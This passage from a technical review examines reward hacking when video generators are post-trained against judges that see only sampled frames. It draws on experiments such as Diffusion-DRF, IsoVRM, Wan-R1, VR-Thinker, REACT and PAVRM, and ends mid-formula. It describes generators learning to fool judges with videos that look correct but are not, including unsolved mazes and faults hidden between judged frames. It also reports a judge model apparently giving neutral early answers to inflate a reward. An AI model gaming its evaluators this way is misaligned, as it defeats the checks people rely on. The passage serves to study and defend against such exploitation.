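*Diffusion-DRF* tests this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, as the judge. The judge sees ten evenly spaced frames from a 49-frame clip. For questions about physics and visual quality, it also sees ten frames from a real video with the same caption. The researchers retrained the generator with fewer frames and scored each version on VBench-2.0.

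| Frames judged | Overall | Creativity | Common sense | Controllability | Human fidelity | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.99 | 53.79 | 55.52 | 26.59 | 80.65 | 48.40 |
| 2 | 50.83 | 48.43 | 48.10 | 27.50 | 80.96 | 54.14 |
| 4 | 51.45 | 43.22 | 53.51 | 27.64 | 78.40 | 54.45 |
| 6 | 52.19 | 43.85 | 55.23 | 29.25 | 78.88 | 53.75 |
| 8 | 54.80 | 54.50 | 55.81 | 28.10 | 79.61 | 56.03 |
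| 10 | 55.38 | 54.58 | 56.96 | 27.98 | 80.51 | 56.85 |

When the judge saw two, four or six frames, the trained generator scored worse overall than the untrained one. Three runs of the ten-frame version had a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain all of the drop. The overall score for two frames, 50.83, looks like a misprint, because the overall score is the average of the five category scores, which here is 51.83. If the category scores are right, two frames did slightly better than four, and scores rise steadily only from four frames up.

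The common-sense category, which covers whether motion makes sense and whether objects persist, fell by 7.4 points with two judged frames and had nearly recovered with six. Worse motion between the judged frames would explain this, but so would bad feedback from the judge. Two frames can't show whether a person sat down smoothly, so the judge's answers about movement become unreliable, and training on them can damage the whole clip, including the judged frames. The benchmark scores don't distinguish between these two explanations.

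The creativity score fell by about ten points with four and six judged frames and returned to its starting level with eight, which accounts for most of the jump in the overall score between six and eight. This category partly measures how much clips for the same prompt differ, and it's hard to see why hidden frames would affect that. Each row also comes from a single run. The physics score rose well above its starting level even with two judged frames, so the results don't fit a simple account in which fewer judged frames mean worse motion and worse physics.

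The judge's instructions list flicker among the visual faults to look for, and jitter and teleporting objects among the physical ones, but the judge can't see faults that come and go between its ten frames. The human evaluation didn't measure these faults either, because annotators rated only how well each clip matched its prompt and had no place to record flicker. Sixteen annotators compared 600 pairs of clips from the trained and untrained generators. They preferred the trained one in 29% of comparisons and the untrained one in 17%, and called the rest ties.

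### How training against other judges went wrong

*Diffusion-DRF* also tracked the VBench-2.0 score over long training runs with different judges. With PickScore, the image scorer, the generator deteriorated early and fell far below its starting level. With VideoReward, which the paper calls VideoAlign, it improved to a best score of 53.55 at the 500-step checkpoint and then slowly declined. With the paper's own judge, it stayed above its starting level for longer and had its best checkpoint at 1,500 steps, but it also collapsed after about 3,000.

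Scores that rise and then fall are a typical sign of reward hacking. For PickScore, the category scores suggest that the skipped frames played no part in the decline. The best checkpoint trained on PickScore scored 3.4 points below the untrained generator, and the fall in creativity, from 53.79 to 35.97, accounts for the entire loss. The diversity measure within that category dropped from 58.6 to 29.5, so clips for the same prompt had become much more alike. The researchers also saw visual styles that the prompt hadn't requested. Motion Rationality, which measures whether movement makes sense, barely changed, from 37.36 to 36.78.

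An unwanted style is visible in any frame, and a lack of variety shows up in a comparison of several clips, so a judge that read all 49 frames would not have detected either one better. These figures describe only the best checkpoint, though, and later ones may have had other faults. The paper reports that its own judge scored ten sampled frames, but not how many frames PickScore and VideoReward scored.

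### Better faces, worse mechanics

Li and colleagues trained Wan2.2-TI2V-5B by GRPO with three different rewards: VideoReward, IsoVRM-Q2 and IsoVRM-VR. The two IsoVRM models have the same architecture as VideoReward but learned from planted defects, and IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward's weights. All three sample two frames per second, which is about ten frames of a 121-frame clip at this generator's usual 24 frames per second. With fourfold compression in time, the clip has 31 latent steps, so ten evenly spaced frames leave 21 steps without a judged frame.

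The average over the 18 dimensions of VBench-2.0 rose with every reward. The individual dimensions moved in different directions:

| Dimension | Clips | Before training | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Identity | 128 | 72.5 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 77.1 |
| Human Clothes | 191 | 91.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Human Anatomy | 264 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 |
| Multi-View Consistency | 97 | 30.7 | 33.4 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
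| Dynamic Spatial Relationship | 69 | 27.5 | 47.8 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Mechanics | 57 | 64.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 55.3 |
| Motion Rationality | 58 | 44.8 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 41.4 |
| Motion Order Understanding | 181 | 19.9 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Dynamic Attribute | 94 | 12.8 | 11.7 | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| Average of all 18 | | 47.3 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |

The first three rows concern faces, bodies and clothes, which a judge can assess well from frames half a second apart, and they improved with all three rewards. Mechanics, the sense of motion, the order of events and changes in an object's attributes all depend on what happens over time, and they got worse with all three. This seems to be what one would predict for a judge that is given sparse frames. The exception is Dynamic Spatial Relationship, which concerns objects that change position but improved with all three rewards.

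The fall in Mechanics is uncertain because the score rests on only 57 clips, so the falls of 9 to 12 points correspond to about five to seven clips. If each clip either passes or fails, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about nine points, though using the same prompts for every generator reduces this somewhat. All three falls are also measured from the same starting score of 64.4. If that score was a few points too high by chance, training would appear to have damaged Mechanics in all three cases. The declines in four dimensions together are better evidence than the decline in Mechanics alone, but those four stand out only after a search through 18 dimensions for a pattern.

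VBench-2.0 uses vision-language models for some of its scores, and these may also see only a sample of the frames. If so, the faults behind the lower Mechanics score were probably visible in sparse frames, and the reward models may have received frames that showed the same faults without lowering their scores enough. Faults that lasted only a few frames could also have become more common without affecting the benchmark. The rise in Human Identity is limited evidence for the same reason, because both the reward model and the benchmark could miss a brief change of face.

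The two IsoVRM rewards are much better than VideoReward at detecting frames in the wrong order, but training on them still didn't prevent the decline. The generator trained on IsoVRM-Q2 scored lowest of the three on both Mechanics and Motion Rationality, so in this case at least, a reward that was better at detecting planted motion faults didn't lead to better mechanics.

The overall gain depends on two dimensions, Diversity and Multi-View Consistency. Without them, the trained generators average between 47.9 and 49.0, and the untrained one averages 48.3. Li and colleagues also asked people to compare clips, using 80 prompts and three rounds of ratings. The raters chose clips from the IsoVRM-Q2 generator in 55.4% of its comparisons, those from IsoVRM-VR in 51.2% and those from VideoReward in 43.3%, although their choices often differed from one round to the next. No rater compared a trained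 generator with the untrained one, so the study shows which reward led to the clips people liked best, but not whether post-training improved the moving clips.

The weighting of the reward may have contributed to the result. Li and colleagues weighted prompt match at 1.0, and visual quality and motion at 0.5 each, so motion made up only a quarter of the total. A generator could raise its reward while its motion got somewhat worse, even if the judge scored the motion lower.

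### Mazes that only look solved

Most prompts have no single right answer, so researchers need another model or people to check whether a judge was fooled. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training a generator to solve mazes. The generator receives a picture of a maze and makes a video in which an object, such as a ball, moves from the start to the goal. A program can compare the object's path with the correct one.

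Liu and colleagues found that vision-language judges failed badly as rewards for training a video generator to solve mazes. The generator learned to make videos that looked convincing and scored well with the judge but didn't solve the maze. They replaced the judge with a program that tracks the moving object through every frame. Half of the new reward depends on how many steps are correct before the first mistake, 30% on whether the entire path is right, and 20% on whether the maze stays unchanged.

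The generator had already learned from example solutions. Further training with this reward raised its share of exactly correct paths from 33.3% to 61.1% on regular mazes and from 38.9% to 90.3% on mazes with traps, but lowered it from 56.9% to 47.9% on irregular mazes with curved paths.

This is good evidence of reward hacking, because the correct path is known, but much weaker evidence about the effect of skipped frames. If a ball passes through a wall between two judged frames, the judge sees it on one side and then on the other, and might assume it took a legal detour. But the judge may also be unable to follow a path through a maze even when it receives every frame. In the question-answering tests described earlier, models often answered wrongly even when the frames contained enough information. Replacing the judge with a tracking program changed both the number of frames and the method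 of checking. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues could give the tracking program only every eighth frame and see whether the generator learned to cut through walls.

The part of the reward meant to keep the maze unchanged also uses only a sample of frames. A wall that vanished for a few frames outside the sample and then returned wouldn't lower this part of the reward, although the tracked path might still reveal any illegal shortcut.

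### Explanations that don't depend on skipped frames

The judges in *InstructVideo* and *Reward-Forcing* were image scorers, which couldn't assess motion even in the frames they received, and spreading their influence over more frames made the results worse. Their use is enough to explain the loss of motion in both cases, whether or not frames were skipped. This explanation doesn't apply to the runs of Li and colleagues, because VideoReward and its relatives process their frames together.

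A preference for still clips could affect those judges as well. In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a strong negative correlation between the amount of motion in a clip and its visual quality score. This is because a person who stands still has no blurred arms, and her face is easier to draw consistently. If a reward combines motion with several aspects of visual quality, the generator can raise the total by producing less motion, even if the judge has seen every frame and learned its preferences correctly from people.

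Their remedy acts on pairs of clips in direct preference optimisation. Let $\Delta$ be the motion score of the preferred clip minus that of the rejected one, with movement of objects and of the camera added together. The weights in training are

$$w_{\text{preferred}} = 0.5 + \sigma(\Delta), \qquad w_{\text{rejected}} = 2 - w_{\text{preferred}}.$$

If both clips score the same on motion, each has a weight of 1. If the preferred clip scores two points lower, its weight falls to 0.62 and the rejected clip's rises to 1.38, so the generator learns less from the preferred clip. This correction does not depend on which frames the judge sees.

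The preference for stillness could explain some of the changes that Li and colleagues measured. A face is easier to keep the same when the person hardly moves, and a prompt about mechanics requires something to happen. With VideoReward, the score for following camera-movement instructions fell from 15.7 to 7.4. But that score rose slightly with IsoVRM-Q2, and the large gain in Dynamic Spatial Relationship is hard to achieve with still clips. Measuring movement directly before and after training would help settle the question. In the *CoRe* run described earlier, the reward model scored latents and movement still fell by more than half, so stillness can develop without frame sampling.

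General over-optimisation is the broadest of the rival explanations. Any imperfect score stops matching real quality if training pushes it far enough. *Diffusion-DRF* provides a useful comparison here, because some of its runs changed the questions and kept the same ten judged frames:

| Questions put to the judge | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 52.99 |
| Match to the prompt only | 52.15 |
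| Visual quality only | 52.45 |
| Physics only | 51.81 |
| All three | 55.38 |

Training on any one group of questions lowered the generator's overall score, while training on all three together raised it by 2.4 points. Every run used the same sampling, so that can't explain the difference. With physics questions alone, the physics score rose from 48.40 to 56.28, but the creativity score fell from 53.79 to 37.04.

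The best and worst of these rows differ by 3.6 points, which is about the same as the gap between the best and worst frame counts. In this set-up, the number of frames the judge reads and what it has to assess seem to matter about equally, so not every decline after post-training should be attributed to the frames the judge skipped.

### No direct measurement of judged and unjudged frames

Comparing judged with unjudged frames could help to test these rival explanations. An unwanted style, a preference for stillness or a badly balanced set of questions should affect both in much the same way, whereas a gap caused by the sampler should follow the sampling grid. Average scores for whole clips can't show this difference.

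Literature searches turned up no study that compares quality on judged and unjudged frames before and after training, though such a comparison could be in the appendix of a paper on another subject. None of the results described above separates quality by frame position. For now, the claim that generators learn to neglect the frames between the judged ones is a prediction, with no known direct evidence for or against it.

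The experiments differ in how close they came to such a measurement:

| Judge | Frames scored in training | Same positions every time? | How the researchers measured the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 4 of 16, weighted towards the middle | No | HPSv2 on frames 0, 4, 8 and 12 |
| ImageReward | Only the last | Yes | VBench |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10 of 49 | Yes | VBench-2.0, and people who rated the match to the prompt |
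| VideoReward and the IsoVRM models | About 10 of 121 | Yes | VBench-2.0, and people who compared the trained generators |

Yuan and colleagues unintentionally came closest to testing whether a generator improves most in the frames weighted most heavily in training. In the final version of their training, frame 8 had a weight of 1, while frames 0, 4 and 12 had weights of 0.02 or less. Their evaluation scored the same four frames. Reporting the four ratings separately, before and after training, would have shown whether the improvement was concentrated in the middle of the video. Their generator gives each frame its own latent step, so uneven quality from temporal compression wouldn't have affected the comparison.

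The last-frame experiment in *Reward-Forcing* would be almost as easy to extend. ImageReward could rate every frame of the finished clips, and scores that rose sharply at the end would indicate that the gains from rewarding the last frame had not fully spread to earlier frames. Clips from the generator without reward training would need to be rated too, because clips made in chunks may get worse towards the end for other reasons.

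For current generators, Li and colleagues' training runs are a better starting point. They tested their generators every 50 training steps on 512 held-out prompts. If they saved those clips, they could run the shifted-grid check described earlier on them, without any new training, to see whether a gap appears and when.

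## Giving the judge more frames, other frames or better training

Extra frames increase the compute needed to judge every clip in every group, and they helped only some judges in the tests with planted defects. A developer can instead sample the same number of frames from different points in the clip, which takes the least compute, or keep the same frame positions and train the judge to notice more.

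### Random positions

If the score is the average quality of the frames the judge reads, and the sampler draws those frames at random, the expected score is the average quality of the whole clip, as in the calculation for InstructVideo. In the earlier trade-off example, the quality of the judged frames rose from 60 to 70 while that of the others fell to 57. With a fixed grid, that change raises the score by ten points, but with random sampling it lowers the expected score from 60 to 58.6.

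Even when a judge compares frames instead of simply averaging over them, the generator can't gain by favouring certain positions if the sampler picks all positions equally often. One way to do this is to shift an even grid by a random number of frames. A stride of nine suits an 81-frame clip, because each of the nine possible shifts gives nine frames and every frame belongs to exactly one shift. Four of the nine shifts then include a frame from a fault in frames 38 to 41, which the ordinary grid always misses.

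The drawback of random positions is noise. In the earlier example of a generator late in training, the scores have a variance of 0.035, of which 0.025, or 71%, comes from the particular frames the judge sees. With a fixed grid, the generator can learn from this part of the score because the judge sees the same positions every time. When the positions are random, this part pushes training in a different direction for each group and cancels out only slowly. Reading 40 frames would cut the frame-specific variance from 0.025 to about 0.006 but take four times as much compute.

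Choosing frame positions at random also does little to catch faults between neighbouring frames. Randomly shifting an evenly spaced grid doesn't change the spacing, so with a stride of eight, a clip that alternates between bright and dark frames still looks steadily bright or steadily dark. Ten independent random frames contain 1.1 adjacent pairs on average, but 29% of draws contain none, and a draw includes the frames on both sides of any particular jump only 1.4% of the time.

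No experiment in the previous section compared fixed with random frame positions for a judge that reads frames together. The case for random positions therefore rests on this argument, which applies only to faults the judge can recognise in the frames it receives.

### Short bursts of adjacent frames

A judge that reads ten evenly spaced frames could instead read five pairs of neighbouring frames, for the same 5,000 or so tokens. The table compares the two for an 81-frame clip, with the pairs at frames 8–9, 24–25, 40–41, 56–57 and 72–73.

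| | Ten spread frames | Five adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reading a one-frame fault | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Chance of reading part of a four-frame fault | 43.6% | 32.1% |
| Chance of reading both sides of a sudden jump | 0% | 6.3% |
| Chance of reading two neighbours within one second of flicker | 0% | 93.9% |
| Longest unread stretch | 8 frames | 14 frames |

Pairs are much better for catching flicker that lasts a while, because any pair inside the flickering stretch shows a bright frame next to a dark one. Both samplers will probably miss a single jump. Pairs are worse for catching brief faults visible in a single frame, and a judge that samples only five moments may miss an event the prompt asked for.

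The advantage is clear in the earlier example of a stuttering clip, where each picture stays on screen for nine frames. Ten spread frames contain only one repeated picture, but four of the five pairs consist of two identical pictures, and the pair at frames 8–9 shows more than half a second of movement in a sixteenth of a second. This is very strong evidence of stutter, provided the judge knows how far apart the frames are. Two identical pictures half a second apart would mean that nothing moved, which may be what the prompt requested.

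The positions of the pairs should vary from group to group, both for the same reason as before and because fixed pairs can misrepresent the clip. All five pairs in the table happen to straddle the border between two latent steps, where compression tends to cause flicker, but only a quarter of all neighbouring pairs do. Two frames also can't show whether a movement is jerky, because that requires comparing the movement between the first and second frames with the movement between the second and third. Bursts of three frames would show it, but nine frames would then cover only three moments.

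In post-training, bursts add the risk that a judge given pairs of neighbouring frames could strengthen the preference for still clips, because those frames agree most easily when nothing moves. Alternating between bursts and spread frames from one group to the next would limit this risk, since the spread frames show whether the requested action took place. A reward model such as VideoReward, which learned from frames half a second apart, would probably need retraining before it could use either kind of burst.

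### Letting the judge choose its frames

VR-Thinker, the judge of Wang and colleagues, can request more frames while it reasons. It compares two clips made for the same prompt and starts with eight evenly spaced frames, four from each clip. The prompt gives the total number of frames, so the model has the information it needs to request others. It then works in rounds:

1. It writes a short summary of the frames it has just received.
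2. It compares the clips on prompt match, visual quality and motion.
3. If the evidence is enough, it gives a final answer. Otherwise it gives a provisional answer with a confidence level and lists the frames it wants.
4. A program adds those frames to the input, and the next round begins.

Retrieved frames would soon fill the model's context, so the program removes them after $p$ rounds and keeps only the written summaries. If $N_{\text{in}}$ is the number of initial frames, $N_{\text{ex}}$ the number of frames per request and $V_t$ the number of tokens per frame, the input takes up about

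$$T_{\text{total}} \approx (N_{\text{in}} + p\,N_{\text{ex}})\,V_t$$

tokens. With eight initial frames, eight per request, $p = 1$ and 500 tokens per frame, that is 8,000 tokens. After three requests the model has read up to 32 frames, which would take 16,000 tokens if they all stayed. The update rule in the paper actually keeps $p+1$ batches, which would make the total 12,000. Either way, the number of image tokens doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The price is that the model can't compare a new frame directly with one from an earlier request, only with its own description of it.

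The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on 1,200 reasoning examples written by GPT-4o, then on its own correct answers, and finally with GRPO. One part of the GRPO reward encourages the model to request frames when fewer than a fifth of its answers to a question do so. Another part rewards answers that improve from one round to the next. Increasing this second part didn't raise accuracy further. They suspect that the model learned to give neutral early answers to leave more room for improvement later, which would be a form of reward hacking.

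The next table compares VR-Thinker with UnifiedReward-Think, which also reasons in writing but can't request frames. The accuracies are percentages and leave out ties, and the latencies are for a single A800 GPU.

| Judge | Frames | VideoGen-Reward | GenAI-Bench | MJ-Bench-Video | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think | 8 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 71.9 | 5.4 s |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 32 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 72.5 | 10.3 s |
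| UnifiedReward-Think | 256 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 73.1 | out of memory |
| VR-Thinker | 8, then on request | 80.5 | 82.3 | 75.6 | 7.6 s |

With ties included, VR-Thinker scores 71.8%, 68.7% and 67.3%. Giving UnifiedReward-Think four times as many frames added only 0.6 or 0.7 points, and VR-Thinker did better than the 32-frame version in less time. But the two models were trained differently, so these results don't show how much of the difference comes from choosing frames.

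A separate, more specific test replaced the frames VR-Thinker requested with random frames from the same clips, and accuracy fell clearly. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model's reasoning referred to frames it didn't receive. VR-Thinker also loses less accuracy on long clips than UnifiedReward-Think does. On the longest tenth of the clips in each benchmark, its accuracy was 0.8 or 0.9 points below its overall result, compared with 2.3 to 4.0 points for UnifiedReward-Think. This is consistent with a fixed number of frames becoming too sparse as clips get longer.

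In another test, the researchers doubled the length of the videos by repeating frames at random positions, and VR-Thinker's accuracy fell by less than a point. They count this as robustness to redundant information, but the repeated frames would also make the videos visibly stutter. If both clips in a pair stutter, the original preference can still be right, so the result doesn't show whether VR-Thinker would penalise stutter when only one clip has it.

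A model that can request more frames must decide whether to do so based on the first frames it sees. Four evenly spaced frames of an 81-frame clip, including both ends, leave gaps of about 26 frames, or 1.6 seconds. A four-frame fault appears in one of those four frames in only 10 of its 78 possible positions, or 12.8%. In the other positions, the model has to request more frames for some reason other than seeing the fault.

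The model often searches skipped frames even when the answer is already clear, which the paper calls "overly cautious" reasoning. This happens mainly when two clips look almost the same or when something from the prompt is missing. In one example, the prompt describes a girl walking, one clip shows only an empty street, and the model requests more frames in case she appears in them. Near-identical clips are common within a GRPO group, so this extra searching could expose some faults in the skipped frames.

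Letting the model request more frames doesn't help when one clip looks clearly better in the first four frames and has its fault elsewhere. Neither a close comparison nor a missing object prompts the model to search, so it can give its final answer at once. Post-training a generator on this judge would favour such clips. The paper doesn't test this case, but IsoVRBench's method would suit it well. A test could plant a fault outside the initial frames and count how often the model requests a frame that shows it.

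The requested frames may still be too far apart. In the example with the girl, the model requests four frames from each clip, spaced four frames apart. These would catch every fault lasting four frames in the stretch they cover, but no two are adjacent, so the judge could still miss fast flicker.

Judging also takes longer in post-training, because VR-Thinker compares clips in pairs. Comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight clips takes about three and a half minutes at 7.6 seconds each. One GPU can run up to nine comparisons at once, which shortens the wait, but a version of UnifiedReward that doesn't write out its reasoning takes only 0.9 seconds to answer with eight frames.

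### Scoring distortions frame by frame

A judge may also need to read single frames better. *Thinking with Frames* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents REACT, a reward model that looks for bodies and objects with the wrong structure. It scores each frame from 1 to 5 and labels any of eight faults it finds: deformed limbs, extra limbs, missing limbs, deformed torsos, deformed faces, collapsed objects, motion blur, and objects that pass through each other.

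Its training set has 15,000 pairs of frames. The two frames usually come from the same moment in clips that different generators made from the same prompt. Annotators drew boxes around the faults and chose the better frame. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote reasoning that led to those labels, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned from 6,000 of these examples before a final stage of GRPO training.

On a test set of 2,100 frames, REACT flagged 86.6% of the distorted ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 50.9% and the untrained Qwen model only 8.9%, so general models overlook many malformed bodies even when shown the right frame. REACT recognised only 59.4% of the normal frames as normal and flagged the rest as distorted. These figures need some caution because the other models' results imply that the test set has about five distorted frames for every normal one. REACT's published precision and recall don't fit that ratio,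 so at least one of them may be wrong.

REACT also adapts its sampling to what it finds. At a budget of two frames per second, it spends half on a first pass, which gives about five frames from a five-second clip. The scores decide where the rest go:

- If all the frames score high, the second batch fills the gaps between them.
- If they all score low, the second batch comes from close to the first frames.
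- If the scores are mixed, the second batch comes from around the frames that scored below average.

The clip's score is the average over both batches. With the same number of frames, this raised agreement with human preferences on 500 pairs of videos from 72.5% to 81.3% without ties, and from 51.9% to 61.0% with ties. UnifiedReward, the best existing video judge tested, reached 70.1% without ties and 41.6% with ties.

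REACT does better than VR-Thinker when the first frames show no fault, because it always uses its whole frame budget. If the first five frames look clean, it ends up with roughly the ordinary ten-frame grid and the ordinary chance of catching a brief fault. But those first five positions have more influence than the others, because a fault at one of them brings more bad frames into the average, while a fault between them counts at most once. A generator trained against REACT would therefore gain most by keeping those five frames clean, unless the sampler changed their positions.

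Adaptive sampling doesn't help with flicker, because REACT scores each frame separately. Wang and colleagues say that detecting flashes and sudden disappearances requires information about time, and leave it to future work.

REACT is also too specialised to replace a general judge. In the supplement to *Thinking with Frames*, its visual-quality judgments matched people's on 53.8% of pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench, against 74.6% for VideoReward. The supplement describes REACT as "slightly inferior" there, which understates the 21-point gap.

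REACT did reasonably well as a training signal. The researchers trained Wan2.1-1.3B on its preferences, using a form of direct preference optimisation. The model's VBench score for imaging quality rose from 0.649 to 0.691, and its score for movement rose from 0.527 to 0.536. Scoring frames one by one had reduced motion in some of the earlier experiments with image scorers, but it didn't here. Averaging the scores of REACT and UnifiedReward gave the best results on all five reported measures, which didn't include flicker.

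### Judges that read the whole clip as a latent

A judge can avoid choosing frames by reading the compressed clip before the decoder turns it into pixels. An 81-frame clip compresses to only 21 latent steps, and a video generator is built to process all of them together. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* builds such a judge, PAVRM, from the first eight of the 40 network blocks in Wan2.1.

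PAVRM turns the latent into one feature vector $h_n$ for each position in space and time. It then combines them into a single summary

$$z = \sum_n a_n W h_n,$$

where the weights $a_n$ add up to 1 and $W$ is a learned matrix. A small network turns the summary, after adding a learned vector, into a score. Every part of the clip can affect the result, though a brief fault can still get lost if its weight $a_n$ is tiny.

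PAVRM was trained on about 23,500 clips that people had labelled good or bad. The labelling instructions covered flicker, melting shapes and sudden changes of identity, so the labels cover two of the three defects that sparse judges are likely to miss. But the researchers kept only clips that passed on both physical plausibility and the appearance of the subject, or failed on both. They would have excluded a clip with believable motion and a flickering face, so the labels can't show whether PAVRM detects flicker when it is the only defect.

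On a test set of 400 clips, PAVRM was right 84.2% of the time and VideoReward 78.8%. PAVRM had the advantage of training on clips from the same source, while VideoReward's pass mark was chosen to give the best result on the test set. Reading every frame can't be the whole reason for the difference, because a simple classifier on the generator's unchanged features, which also cover every frame, only matched VideoReward. The improvement came when the researchers trained the generator's network blocks.

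Post-training with PAVRM takes substantially less computation than with a judge that reads pixels. With PAVRM, it used 66.8 GB of memory and took 51 seconds per step for all 81 frames. With the pixel judge, it ran out of memory on the full clip, and with only the first frame it used 55.5 GB and took 72 seconds per step.

That first-frame run is also an extreme case of a fixed sampler. Its judge was the image scorer PickScore. The table shows results for the text-to-video generator at 480p. Subject consistency measures how much each frame resembles the previous frame and the first frame.

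| Further training | Movement, own test set | Subject consistency, own test set | Subject consistency, VBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 97.3 | 92.7 |
| On real videos | 44.0 | 96.6 | 93.2 |
| Weighted by VideoReward's motion score | 60.0 | 95.9 | 92.5 |
| PickScore on the first frame | 38.0 | 92.3 | 90.6 |
| PAVRM on the whole clip | 68.0 | 96.3 | 94.2 |

Consistency fell most in the generator that trained on first frames. A judged-frame gap would produce this result, because if training changes the first frame more than the others, nearly every comparison with the first frame gets worse. More movement can't easily explain the drop, since the other three trained generators made videos with more movement that stayed more consistent. The evidence is still indirect, because the score doesn't show which frames changed, and it comes from only one generator. The first frame also has its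 own latent step, which makes it easier to change separately than any other frame.

After training with PAVRM, the generator made clips with much more motion and little loss of consistency, so using a judge that sees the whole clip didn't lead to still videos here. People also preferred these clips to those from the other forms of training. The paper also reports that more of the clips were acceptable, but that evidence is weaker because it comes partly from PAVRM, the same judge the generator was trained on.

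Compression may still hide faults from PAVRM. The decoder always produces the same frames from the same latent, so two of the generator's clips that look different must have different latents, and the earlier argument about identical scores doesn't apply. But the judge never receives the pixels, so it has to learn from the labels which latents will flicker once decoded. If the decoder makes the first frame of every four slightly worse in all clips, good and bad clips share the fault, and the judge can't learn to detect it from the labels.

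PAVRM's input also differs between training and use. It learned from finished videos that an encoder had compressed again, and the encoder may smooth out a flicker within a group of four frames. During post-training, the judge reads the latent directly from the generator. The paper doesn't test what the encoding loses. A researcher could add alternating brightness to finished clips, encode them and see whether the score falls.

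Each judge of this kind also works in only one latent space. On clips from HunyuanVideo and Veo 3, PAVRM was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a version trained on clips from those generators. PAVRM did worst on nearly noise-free latents, which the paper attributes to fine details specific to each generator.

### Training the judge on planted defects

IsoVRM-Q2 and IsoVRM-VR read no more frames than VideoReward but detect far more in them. Li and colleagues trained both on 160,000 pairs, 20,000 for each of the eight interventions in IsoVRBench. Like the benchmark's pairs, these needed no human labels. IsoVRM-Q2 started from Qwen2-VL-2B, and IsoVRM-VR from VideoReward. Each training run made three passes over the data on eight GPUs, and each judge takes as much compute to run as VideoReward.

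On Temporal Shuffle, IsoVRM-Q2 reached 84.9% and IsoVRM-VR 89.5%, compared with 60.8% for VideoReward. The ten frames of a five-second clip therefore contained plenty of evidence that VideoReward hadn't used. On Frame Hold, both new models scored at least 99.0% without the extra frames, while VideoReward reached only 82.3% with 32 frames, so a judge with the right training didn't need more frames.

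The new judges may, however, have learned shortcuts rather than an understanding of motion. In Frame Hold, repeated frames are exact copies, so a model could learn to look for copies and miss stuttering in generated clips, where each frame may change slightly. In Temporal Shuffle, the model could learn to treat any abrupt cut as a fault. The benchmark can't rule out such shortcuts because, although its prompts are new, its eight kinds of defect are the same as in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Training on seven kinds of defect and testing on the eighth would be more informative.

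Benchmarks with human labels give a more modest result. These accuracies leave out ties:

| Benchmark | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4 | 61.2 | 69.0 |

Impressively, IsoVRM-Q2 comes close to VideoReward on two of the benchmarks without any human preferences. Adding planted defects to VideoReward's training made a clear difference only on VBench-2.0. The gain on MJ-Bench-Video was about three of 116 pairs.

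Even the gain on VBench-2.0 may have little to do with motion. That benchmark compares four generators, and VideoReward misjudges their overall quality. People chose Sora's clips in 61.9% of comparisons and CogVideo's in 28.1%, while VideoReward's scores imply 47.9% and 40.9%. IsoVRM-VR puts the two much further apart, at 70.2% and 9.7%. Most of its gain in accuracy could have come from ranking the generators better. On TemporalBench, which tests whether a model can match videos to descriptions of what happens over time, IsoVRM-VR scored 18.4%, slightly below VideoReward's 21.3%. Generators trained with the two new judges also got worse on mechanics, as described earlier.

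The method would be easy to extend to flicker and identity drift, which are missing from the eight interventions. Sparse sampling sets a limit on this, though. With the basic preference loss, a pair in which clip A is better than clip B changes the judge's weights $\phi$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\phi \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \bigl(1-\sigma(r_A-r_B)\bigr)\,\bigl(\nabla_\phi r_A - \nabla_\phi r_B\bigr).$$

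If the planted fault lies entirely between the judged frames, the judge receives the same input for both clips. The two gradients on the right then cancel, and the judge learns nothing from the pair. With ten evenly spaced frames and four-frame faults at random positions, this would happen in 56% of pairs. Planted flicker would be most useful together with bursts, which give the judge neighbouring frames to learn from.

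### Judges hardened or updated against reward hacking

Some methods are meant to reduce reward hacking in general. SoliReward changes how a reward model is trained so that it is harder for a generator to exploit. CoRe updates the reward model while the generator trains, so that the reward model's weaknesses don't stay the same throughout.

Neither change restores missing frames, so two clips with the same judged frames still get the same score. CoRe's reward model avoids the sampling problem in a different way, by scoring latents. But as described earlier, a generator trained against a fixed version of it collapsed within 100 steps. This shows that a judge without a frame sampler can still be hacked, so PAVRM may be vulnerable too.

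Updating the judge could help indirectly if the new labels come from people who watch the whole clip. If a generator has learned to sharpen the judged frames and neglect the rest, people would mark its clips down, and the updated judge might learn to give lower scores to unusually sharp frames. This works only while the fault in the unseen frames leaves a trace in the frames the judge sees. Once the generator produces the same fault without the trace, new labels can't help the judge tell faulty clips from good ones.

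## Measurements that read every frame

A program can find some of the faults that fall between judged frames without using a vision-language model. It compares each frame with the next, by subtracting pixel values or by using small networks that measure movement or resemblance. An 81-frame clip gives 80 comparisons, none of which use a judge's tokens. However, each check measures only a narrow property and flags some ordinary events as faults.

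The usual definitions come from *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), the source of several scores reported above. It divides video quality into 16 dimensions, five of which concern change over time: flicker, motion smoothness, subject consistency, background consistency, and amount of movement.

### Differences between consecutive frames

The simplest measure of flicker is how much the average pixel changes from one frame to the next. For a clip with frames $f_0$ to $f_{T-1}$ and pixel values from 0 to 255, it is

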